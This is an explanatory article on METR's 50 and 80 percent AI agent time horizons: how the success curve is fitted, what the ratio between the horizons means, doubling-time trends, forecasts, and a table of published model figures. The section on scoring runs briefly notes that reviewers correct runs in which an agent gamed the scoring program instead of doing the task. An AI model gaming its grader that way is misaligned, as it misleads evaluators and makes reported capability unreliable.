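# Whether the gap between 80 percent and 50 percent AI agent time horizons is narrowing

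## What are the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons, and how are they calculated?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the agent completes with a stated chance of success. An agent here means a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue step by step. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has applied it to models from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to models from 2026.

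METR publishes a 50 percent and an 80 percent time horizon for each model. These are the task lengths at which the agent's fitted chance of success is 50 percent and 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person without prior context takes to complete the task. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so the 80 percent horizon is always shorter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found it to be four to six times shorter. The horizon ratio is the 50 percent horizon divided by the 80 percent horizon. If it has shrunk over the years, the length of task that agents complete dependably has grown proportionally faster than the length they complete only half the time.

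The ratio is of interest partly because of reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Epoch AI observed in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that programming and mathematics suit this training because a computer can check the answers. Reasoning models might owe their longer horizons to greater consistency between attempts, or to a higher peak ability that they reach only in some attempts. The horizon ratio might help distinguish these explanations, but how well it can do so depends on how METR calculates it.

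### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. They took 97 software tasks from HCAST, which take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, which take eight hours each. METR wrote the remaining 66, called Software Atomic Actions, for the study. These are single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. METR needed these very short tasks to measure models from before 2023.

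In one of the shortest tasks, the agent must identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In a task rated at 56 minutes, the agent gets some data files in one format and examples of the same kind of data in another. It has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent must speed up a Python tool that tests trading strategies on past data. It has to write custom code for graphics chips, aiming to make the tool thirty times faster while keeping everything the tool does intact. Similar tasks form a task family, and an agent tends to get similar results on tasks within a family.

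METR has revised the suite twice since, so there are three generations of estimates: TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the whole suite came to 228 tasks in 79 families. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described this larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed most of it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced TH2. The update added tasks far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

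METR measures a task's human time by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as a one-hour task. The original suite took more than 800 timed attempts and 2,529 hours, and 21 tasks still relied on researchers' estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks in TH1.1 typically had about four timed attempts, and that 29 percent of tasks used an expert's figure instead of measured times.

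These times are rough, and probably too long for anyone who already knows the project. When METR tested the method on coding tasks from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect and makes the times too short, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

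If every human time is too long by the same factor, both horizons are too long by that factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. An error that grows or shrinks with task length could distort the ratio. Such an error is possible because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, a weakness that Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, acknowledged in a later note for METR.

### From repeated runs to a success curve

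An agent attempts each task several times, starting fresh each time, with limits on time and text. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. A program scores each run. Many tasks are scored only as pass or fail. For the others, METR converts the score to a pass or a fail using a threshold set at human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.

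The result is a list of passes and fails, each paired with the time the task takes a human. Large task families would otherwise dominate the list, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task in a family of nine counts a third as much as a task that stands alone.

Through these data METR fits a success curve, the agent's chance of success as a function of human time. The formula is

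chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where:

- t is the human time of the task.
- h is a length of time that the fit finds for each agent.
- β is the slope, which the fit also finds for each agent. It sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and its value at x = 0 is exactly one half.

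METR fits the curve using logistic regression, which finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, after the weighting. The procedure also includes a small penalty that discourages extreme slopes. METR uses release dates only after fitting, when it plots the horizons of many models against time and calculates how fast they double.

Both horizons come from this same curve. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the sigmoid's input is zero, and the chance of success is one half. So h is the 50 percent horizon.

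The 80 percent horizon takes one more step. A chance of 80 percent means odds of four to one, and the sigmoid reaches 0.8 when x equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Write t₈₀ for the 80 percent horizon. With natural logarithms throughout,

β(ln h − ln t₈₀) = ln 4

ln(h / t₈₀) = ln 4 / β

h / t₈₀ = 4^(1/β)

In the last line, the horizon ratio depends only on β, the slope of the success curve. An agent with a two-minute horizon and one with a ten-hour horizon have the same ratio if their curves have the same slope. A steeper curve always means a smaller ratio, so within METR's formula, asking whether the gap between the two horizons has narrowed is the same as asking whether success curves have become steeper.

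There is a trap in the units. METR's published slopes go with logarithms to base 2, so that β describes what happens each time a task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average β on its original suite at roughly 0.6, and equates a β of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds of failure per doubling, which is e^0.25. Nguyen and Fithian likewise write the formula with base 2. In these units the ratio is

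h / t₈₀ = 2^(1.386/β)

and a β of 0.6 gives 2^2.31, or about 5, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues reported. Anyone who puts 0.6 into the natural-logarithm version gets 4^(1/0.6), about 10, which is twice the right answer. To convert a per-doubling slope to natural logarithms, divide it by 0.693.

The ratio is fairly sensitive to β. At 0.5 per doubling it is nearly 7, and at 0.7 it is just under 4.

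### A worked example

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was the leading model when METR first published the measure. METR originally reported the model's 50 percent horizon as 59 minutes and its 80 percent horizon as 15 minutes, so the horizon ratio is 59/15, or about 3.9.

The same formula gives the slope, β, from the ratio of the two horizons. The base-2 logarithm of 3.93 is 1.98, so the 80 percent horizon is almost two doublings below the 50 percent horizon. Dividing 1.386 by 1.98 gives a β of 0.70 per doubling. If task length is measured in natural logarithms instead, the slope is 1.01, and 4^(1/1.01) gives the same ratio of about 3.9. Each time task length doubles, the agent's odds of success fall by a factor of e^0.70, or about 2.

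With h and β in hand, the curve gives a chance of success for any length of task:

| Human time of the task | Fitted chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 66% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

All six rows of the table are calculated from two fitted numbers. METR fitted one curve to Claude's results on tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, and the 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes is the task length at which that curve crosses 80 percent. METR did not collect a set of 15-minute tasks and check that Claude passed 80 percent of them.

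Two parameters cannot fit the top and the bottom of the curve separately. As Kwa explained in his note for METR, an agent that gets better at tasks well beyond its 50 percent horizon can therefore end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon. The extra successes on long tasks can flatten the whole curve enough that it crosses 80 percent at a shorter task length. Suppose they raise an agent's h from 60 to 70 minutes and lower its β from 0.7 to 0.6. Its 80 percent horizon then drops from about 15 minutes to 14, even if its results on short tasks have not changed. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for studying high success rates, but thought that METR had too few tasks to fit one with more than a couple of extra parameters.

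A time horizon measures task length by how long the task would take a person, not by how long an agent can work alone. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, which means that the agent has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

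### Why 50 percent, and why not 99

METR took its choice of 50 percent from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardized exams. In that theory, a test-taker's ability is the difficulty of a question they have a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. Exam designers infer a question's difficulty from how test-takers do on it, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

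The horizon is also easiest to measure at the midpoint, where the curve is steepest and a small error in the success rate changes the horizon only slightly. With β at 0.6, reading the curve at 49 percent instead of 50 changes the horizon by about 5 percent. The same one-point error at 80 percent changes it by about 7 percent, which is still tolerable. Near the top, the curve is almost flat, and reading it at 98 percent instead of 99 more than doubles the horizon.

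Kwa warned that a 50 percent horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. The 80 percent horizon addresses this concern slightly, but Kwa later described it as "kind of an afterthought". He and his colleagues at METR computed it to check that the growth trend did not depend on the choice of 50 percent, not to measure dependability.

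METR doesn't publish 95 or 99 percent horizons. Kwa and colleagues judged their set of tasks too small to measure the 95 percent horizon with confidence. For 99 percent, Kwa estimated in his note that METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score at most 98 percent, so every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. Many of the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

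For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula still gives a 95 percent horizon of about three minutes and a 99 percent horizon of under 40 seconds. The 99 percent figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and it falls close to where that shape fits poorly. Kwa and colleagues noted a jump in success rates at the one-minute mark, where the data switch from the very short tasks to HCAST.

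Because the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess, but the two trends support it less strongly than two independent measurements would, because both come from the same fitted curves.

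## Have 80 percent horizons doubled faster than 50 percent horizons since 2019?

The 80 percent and 50 percent horizons have doubled at almost exactly the same pace since 2019. In the first version of METR's paper, the 80 percent horizon took one day longer to double than the 50 percent horizon, and in a later version it took three days less. All four doubling times are a little over 200 days, so the differences are about 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent. Whether such a difference narrows the gap depends partly on how one measures it.

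### Ratio, minutes and months

People who compare the two horizons may be thinking of the ratio between them, the difference in minutes, or the lag in calendar time. The lag is how long it takes until the 80 percent horizon of new agents reaches today's 50 percent horizon. These three measures can move in different directions. Suppose the best agent has a 50 percent horizon of one hour and an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes, and both horizons double every 207 days:

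| Time passed | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio | Difference | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 5 | 48 minutes | 16 months |
| 7 months | 2 hours | 24 minutes | 5 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 16 months |
| 20 months | 8 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes | 5 | 6 hours 24 minutes | 16 months |

In this example, the difference in minutes grows eightfold even though the success curve keeps the same slope and only shifts toward longer tasks. The difference grows whenever the two horizons share the same exponential growth trend, so its growth is not evidence that agents have become less reliable.

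The lag depends on both the ratio and the speed of progress. If the ratio is R, the 80 percent horizon has to double log₂ R times to reach the present 50 percent horizon. So

lag = D₈₀ × log₂ R

where D₈₀ is the doubling time of the 80 percent horizon. For a ratio of 5, log₂ R is 2.32, and 2.32 doublings of 207 days take 481 days, or about 16 months. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the lag at 14 months in 2025. That figure corresponds to a ratio of 4 if horizons double every seven months, since a factor of 4 is two doublings.

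If both horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's estimate from November 2026, the lag drops to about 8 months with the same ratio of 5. The ratio would have to exceed 20 for the lag to return to 16 months. Users of AI agents could therefore wait half as long for dependable performance even if success curves stayed as steep as before, and the wait could still shorten if the curves became flatter.

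The lag may well be the most useful of these measures for someone deciding when to hand work over to an agent, but it is a poor guide to consistency because any general speed-up shortens it. The ratio doesn't have this problem, since it stays the same when both horizons speed up equally.

### How doubling times determine the ratio

In t days, a horizon with a doubling time of D days doubles t/D times. Write D₅₀ and D₈₀ for the two doubling times. The base-2 logarithm of the 50 percent horizon then rises by t/D₅₀ and that of the 80 percent horizon by t/D₈₀. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two logarithms, so over t days

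change in log₂ R = t(1/D₅₀ − 1/D₈₀)

The ratio has grown if the result is positive and shrunk if it is negative. The starting ratio does not appear on the right-hand side, so the two doubling times show how the ratio has changed but not how large it is.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's paper, reports that the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213 days. These figures come from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date, for 13 models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The later version, retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives 207 and 204 days.

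Six years is about 2,191 days. For the first version, the formula gives

2,191 × (1/212 − 1/213) = 0.049

and 2^0.049 is 1.03, so the ratio widened by about 3 percent. For the later version,

2,191 × (1/207 − 1/204) = −0.156

and 2^−0.156 is 0.90, so the ratio narrowed by about 10 percent. An initial ratio of 5 would have become 5.2 according to one version of the paper and 4.5 according to the other.

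The direction of change therefore reversed between two versions of the same paper. Because METR rounds doubling times to the nearest day, 212 and 213 days are compatible with anything from no change in the ratio to a 7 percent widening, while 207 and 204 days are compatible with a narrowing of 7 to 13 percent. Kwa and colleagues described the two doubling times as equal within the margin of error, and they are right, because the 95 percent confidence interval on the 212-day figure alone runs from 171 to 249 days.

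These results do rule out a dramatic change along the fitted lines. If the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon had shrunk from 20 to 5 in the six years since 2019, the 80 percent horizon would have doubled two more times than the 50 percent horizon. With the 50 percent horizon doubling every 207 days, the 80 percent horizon would have had to double every 174 days, and METR's fits don't show a difference close to that large.

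### The faster trend since 2023

METR's later estimates describe much faster growth, but most of them cover only the 50 percent horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) compared the original suite, TH1, with the enlarged one, TH1.1. It gave these doubling times for the 50 percent horizon:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
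| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The TH1.1 figure for the whole period comes from a hybrid trend, which combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models, because METR did not rerun those three on the new suite. The two lines therefore share their first three points, which partly explains why they agree at 196 days.

The original paper already contained signs of the speed-up. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 104 days using only models from 2024, and 191 days using models from 2023 onward and leaving out the very short tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real programming problems, they got about 70 days. They thought this figure was too short because the people who estimated task lengths for that benchmark had underestimated how long outside contractors take on the easiest problems. This made weaker models look worse than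 they were and the trend look steeper.

In the latest estimate, from November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons double every 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2. At that rate a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

METR's TH1.1 release gives no 80 percent doubling time to compare with the figures in the table. METR's results page plots 80 percent horizons, but its text gives no fitted doubling time for them either. Using the older 80 percent figure instead would be a mistake. Pairing the paper's 204 days for the 80 percent horizon with TH1.1's 131 days for the 50 percent horizon would imply that the ratio between them had grown eightfold in three years. Nearly all of that growth would come from comparing a six-year trend with a three-year trend on different tasks.

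Changing the task suite from TH1 to TH1.1 alone lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. That reduction is many times larger than the difference between the 50 and 80 percent doubling times in either version of the paper, so comparing the two thresholds is only informative with the same models and tasks.

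Even if the 80 percent doubling time on TH1.1 were fairly close to the 50 percent doubling time of 131 days, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon could have changed a lot. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days later. At 131 days per doubling, the 50 percent horizon doubled about 7.5 times in between. If the 80 percent horizon doubled every 116 days over the same period, the ratio would have halved. If it doubled every 151 days, the ratio would have doubled.

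### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5

Without a fitted 80 percent trend for the recent period, two models can give a rough idea of how the horizons have changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes on TH1. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR reported 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, respectively (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong).

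The two releases were 164 days apart. In that time, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, a rate of one doubling every 135 days. The 80 percent horizon grew by a factor of 1.7, or 0.74 doublings, a rate of one about every 220 days. The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon was therefore larger for the later model.

A doubling time calculated from two models is much less reliable than one from a fitted trend. Starting instead from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 with a 50 percent horizon of 92 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 20 minutes, gives doubling times of about 200 and 350 days, respectively. The 80 percent horizon still doubles more slowly, but both figures are far from the ones that start with Claude. The two comparisons are also not independent evidence, because both end at GPT-5, and an unusually flat success curve for that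 model would affect them equally.

Still, the comparison is a useful check on the six-year figures. The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon rose from 3.9 to 5.5 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is about half a doubling. A change of that size greatly affects doubling times measured over a few months but would barely affect those measured over six years and more than ten doublings.

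A mistake in METR's curve fitting may also have distorted the recent trend. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, reported that the penalty on extreme slopes had been too strong, and that correcting it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Earlier models changed less, so the mistake had made the 50 percent trend look somewhat too fast. If the correction lowered the newest model's horizon by the full 20 percent and didn't change GPT-4's, the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 to about 137 days.

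METR explained in the same note that the mistake had generally lowered all models' 80 percent horizons. If it lowered them all by a similar factor, the 80 percent doubling time would not change. Comparisons of the two trends using data published before METR corrected the mistake in March 2026 would therefore have been somewhat biased toward showing a widening gap.

Saturation also makes the horizons of the newest models hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5 only two and a half months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling every 60 days. But few tasks in the suite are long enough to test such a model, and the data are compatible with anything from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 50 percent horizon may therefore have barely grown since Opus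 4.5, or it may have doubled almost four times.

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. The 50 percent horizon reaches this limit first. If the 50 percent horizon is five times the 80 percent horizon, an agent at the 16-hour limit has an 80 percent horizon of about three hours, and the suite has many more tasks on either side of that length. So for the strongest models on TH1.1, uncertainty about the 50 percent horizon can hide any real difference in how fast the two horizons are growing.

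### What "very similar" rests on

The paper's two pairs of doubling times support METR's description of the 50 and 80 percent trends as "very similar". However, the doubling times are a weaker test than they seem, for a few reasons.

Doubling times measured over a long period change little when the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon changes. Over six years, the 50 percent horizon doubled between ten and eleven times. For the ratio to halve, say from 5 to 2.5, the 80 percent horizon would need only one extra doubling, which would shorten its doubling time from 207 days to 189, or by 9 percent. On a chart that covers a thousandfold increase, two lines whose doubling times differ by 9 percent look nearly parallel, even though a halved ratio would be a striking change in how success depends on task length.

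Smaller changes are even harder to see. If the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon had fallen steadily from 6 to 4, the ends of the range in METR's paper, the 80 percent doubling time would have been 196 days instead of 207.

The same arithmetic limits how much checks on the 50 percent trend can tell us about the ratio. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The estimate of how fast AI is improving is therefore robust, but a 10 percent change would matter a lot for the ratio if it affected only one of the two horizons. It probably affects both in much the same way, since a wrong human time for a task affects the whole success curve, but the 50 percent result alone cannot confirm this.

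The start of the 80 percent trend is also partly an extrapolation. Extending the first version's trends backward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives early 2019 horizons of about 2.6 seconds at 50 percent and about 0.7 seconds at 80 percent. METR's shortest tasks take a person about one second, so the 80 percent horizon of a model like GPT-2 is probably shorter than every task in the suite. In that range, only the assumed shape of the curve determines the horizon. An error in the first model's horizon also changes the slope of the trend more than an error in the middle would.

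GPT-2 can't take in enough text at once to run in METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. That assumption was sensible, since the much stronger GPT-3 scored zero on all of them, and removing the assumed zeros had a negligible effect on the paper's other results. But GPT-2 attempted only tasks of one to 30 seconds, and its 80 percent horizon depends on how steeply its success rate falls within that narrow range.

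The choice of statistical model also matters. The ratio can vary only because METR fits a separate slope for each agent. With one shared slope, the two doubling times are equal by construction. Nguyen and Fithian compared the two approaches on 26 AI models and the TH1.1 tasks. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from curves fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three task weightings.

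The shared slope did better on 11 of the 12 scores, including all three that test the 80 percent horizon. The exception was a score that tests the 50 percent horizon with all tasks weighted equally. So 80 percent horizons predicted success on unseen tasks better when the model used the same ratio for every agent.

This result suggests that much of the variation in METR's published ratios is noise, and any trend in the ratio would have to be detected despite that noise. But it does not prove that the ratio has stayed constant. Giving each agent its own slope adds 25 parameters, and estimating that many from limited data adds noise, which can make predictions worse even if the slopes really do differ a little. The comparison also treats the slopes as unrelated. It did not test a model in which the slope changes gradually with release date, which would need only one extra parameter and would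 address the question of narrowing more directly.

So METR's description of growth rates is fair for the whole period since 2019. The ratio between the two horizons could still have changed substantially, especially if the change began in 2024 or 2025, when reasoning models appeared. The six-year fits in the paper's first version end in early 2025, so they include only a few months of that period.

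### Forecasts that use the 80 percent horizon

Some forecasts of AI progress define their milestones by the 80 percent horizon, so they depend on that horizon's doubling time. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues about how AI might automate its own research. Its chart of 80 percent horizons includes a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

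When METR published its GPT-5 results in August 2025, a reader called β-redex replied to tdo that GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against this curve, which reaches four hours at the end of 2025. Going from 25 minutes to four hours takes about 3.3 doublings, so with less than five months left in the year, the 80 percent horizon would have had to double every 45 days.

Four hours would have been easy to reach at 50 percent. GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes, needed less than one doubling, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed the mark in November 2025 with 4 hours 49 minutes. A reader who checked the curve against METR's more prominent 50 percent figures would have concluded that *AI 2027* was on schedule, but its forecast was for the 80 percent horizon, which is several times shorter.

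Adding the lag between the two horizons to a forecast for the 50 percent horizon gives a forecast for the 80 percent horizon. In the first version of its paper, METR extrapolated its trend and expected agents to reach a 50 percent horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If the 50 percent horizon stays five times as long as the 80 percent horizon and both double about every seven months, the 80 percent horizon would reach one working month some 16 months later, between early 2030 and the middle of 2032.

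Progress since then has been faster. If the 50 percent horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches 167 hours in spring 2027. The 80 percent horizon reaches 167 hours around the end of 2027 if the ratio between the two horizons is 5, and in spring 2028 if it is 10. Doubling the ratio delays an 80 percent milestone by one doubling time, so uncertainty about whether the ratio is 5 or 10 shifts the forecast by seven months at the old pace and less than four at the new one.

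An error in the 80 percent doubling time has a different effect, because it accumulates with each doubling. An 80 percent horizon of one hour must double 7.4 times to reach 167 hours. Using a doubling time of 204 days instead of 207 brings that date forward by only three weeks in more than four years, so which version of METR's paper is right makes little difference to forecasts. But if the 80 percent horizon now doubles every five months while the 50 percent horizon doubles every 3.6, reaching 167 hours takes 37 months instead of 27. Forecasters who use the 50 percent doubling time for an 80 percent milestone are assuming that the two horizons still double at about the same rate.

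The level of the 80 percent horizon is also disputed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80 percent horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If that is correct, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is far larger than in METR's figures. Moss found that this would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole 80 percent trend without changing its slope. The lag formula gives a similar answer, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at 3.6 months each.

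The assumed shape of future growth can matter more than any of this. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), Kwa warned that the forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is highly sensitive to how superexponential horizon growth is, and that there is little data on this. Superexponential growth would also shorten the 80 percent horizon's lag behind the 50 percent horizon with each doubling, even if the ratio between them stayed constant.

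*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated 80 percent horizons with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI in their own research. Extrapolating METR's data to September 2026 gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. No plausible change in the ratio between METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons could explain a discrepancy that large. The discrepancy has more to do with the difference between METR's well-specified tasks and everyday research.

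The *AI 2027* team now leads its forecasts with a different kind of evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) begin with METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now helps with the research. They all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

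## How has the ratio moved from model to model?

The horizon ratio has not fallen steadily from one generation of models to the next. On METR's original suite, TH1, the typical model of 2024 had a 50 percent horizon about five times as long as its 80 percent horizon, and so did the typical model of 2025. On the enlarged suite, TH1.1, the typical ratio was about six for the 2023–2024 models and about six again for the 2025 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a ratio of ten or more in February 2026, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a ratio of 3.9 a month later.

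The table shows the horizons METR has published for each model. Most of the figures come from Wikipedia's *METR* article, which collects them from METR's results page. METR added the last three models in April and May 2026. "Corrected fit" marks horizons from after METR's March 2026 correction.

Most of the times are rounded to whole minutes or seconds, so the ratios for weak models are uncertain. An 80 percent horizon of "1 min" could be anything from 30 to 90 seconds. The table gives a range where rounding could change a ratio by more than a fifth. xAI develops Grok, and Chinese companies develop Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

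| Model | Released | TH1: 50% / 80% | TH1 ratio | TH1.1: 50% / 80% | TH1.1 ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 s / under 0.5 s | over 3 | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 s / 2 s | 3–6 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 s / 10 s | 3.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min / 1 min | 4–11 | 3.5 min / 37 s | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min / 1 min | 6–17 | 3.6 min / 34 s | 6.4 |
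| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 6 min / 1 min | 4–13 | 4 min / 29 s | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 7 min / 2 min | 3–5 | 3 min / 37 s | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min / 2 min | 3–6 | 6 min / 57 s | 6.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 2 min / 25 s | 4–6 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | Jun 2024 | 19 min / 3 min | 5–8 | 11 min / 1 min | 7–23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 5 min / 56 s | 5.4 | – | – |
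| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22 min / 5 min | 4.4 | 19 min / 3 min | 5–8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | Oct 2024 | 30 min / 5 min | 6.0 | 20 min / 2 min | 8–14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 18 min / 4 min | 4.5 | – | – |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 41 min / 6 min | 6.8 | 38 min / 6 min | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min / 15 min | 3.7 | 1 h / 10 min | 6.0 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1 h 34 min / 21 min | 4.5 | 2 h 1 min / 24 min | 5.0 |
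| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 1 h 19 min / 16 min | 4.9 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min / 21 min | 4.1 | 1 h 41 min / 17 min | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 min / 4 min | 8.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Jun 2025 | 40 min / 9 min | 4.4 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 1 h 49 min / 15 min | 7.3 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | – | – | 1 h 41 min / 19 min | 5.3 |
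| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2 h 18 min / 27 min | 5.1 | 3 h 34 min / 32 min | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 45 min / 7 min | 6.4 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 2 h 2 min / 21 min | 5.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | – | – | 3 h 57 min / 43 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 2 h 53 min / 32 min | 5.4 | 3 h 57 min / 41 min | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4 h 49 min / 27 min | 10.7 | 5 h 20 min / 42 min | 7.6 |
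| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 58 min / 12 min | 4.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | – | – | 6 h 34 min / 55 min | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | – | – | 6 h 30 min / 47 min | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | – | 14 h 30 min / 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected fit | Feb 2026 | – | – | 11 h 59 min / 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected fit | Mar 2026 | – | – | 5 h 50 min / 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
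| GPT-5.4, corrected fit | Mar 2026 | – | – | 5 h 42 min / 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, corrected fit | Apr 2026 | – | – | likely 16 h or more / 3 h 6 min | 5.2 or more |

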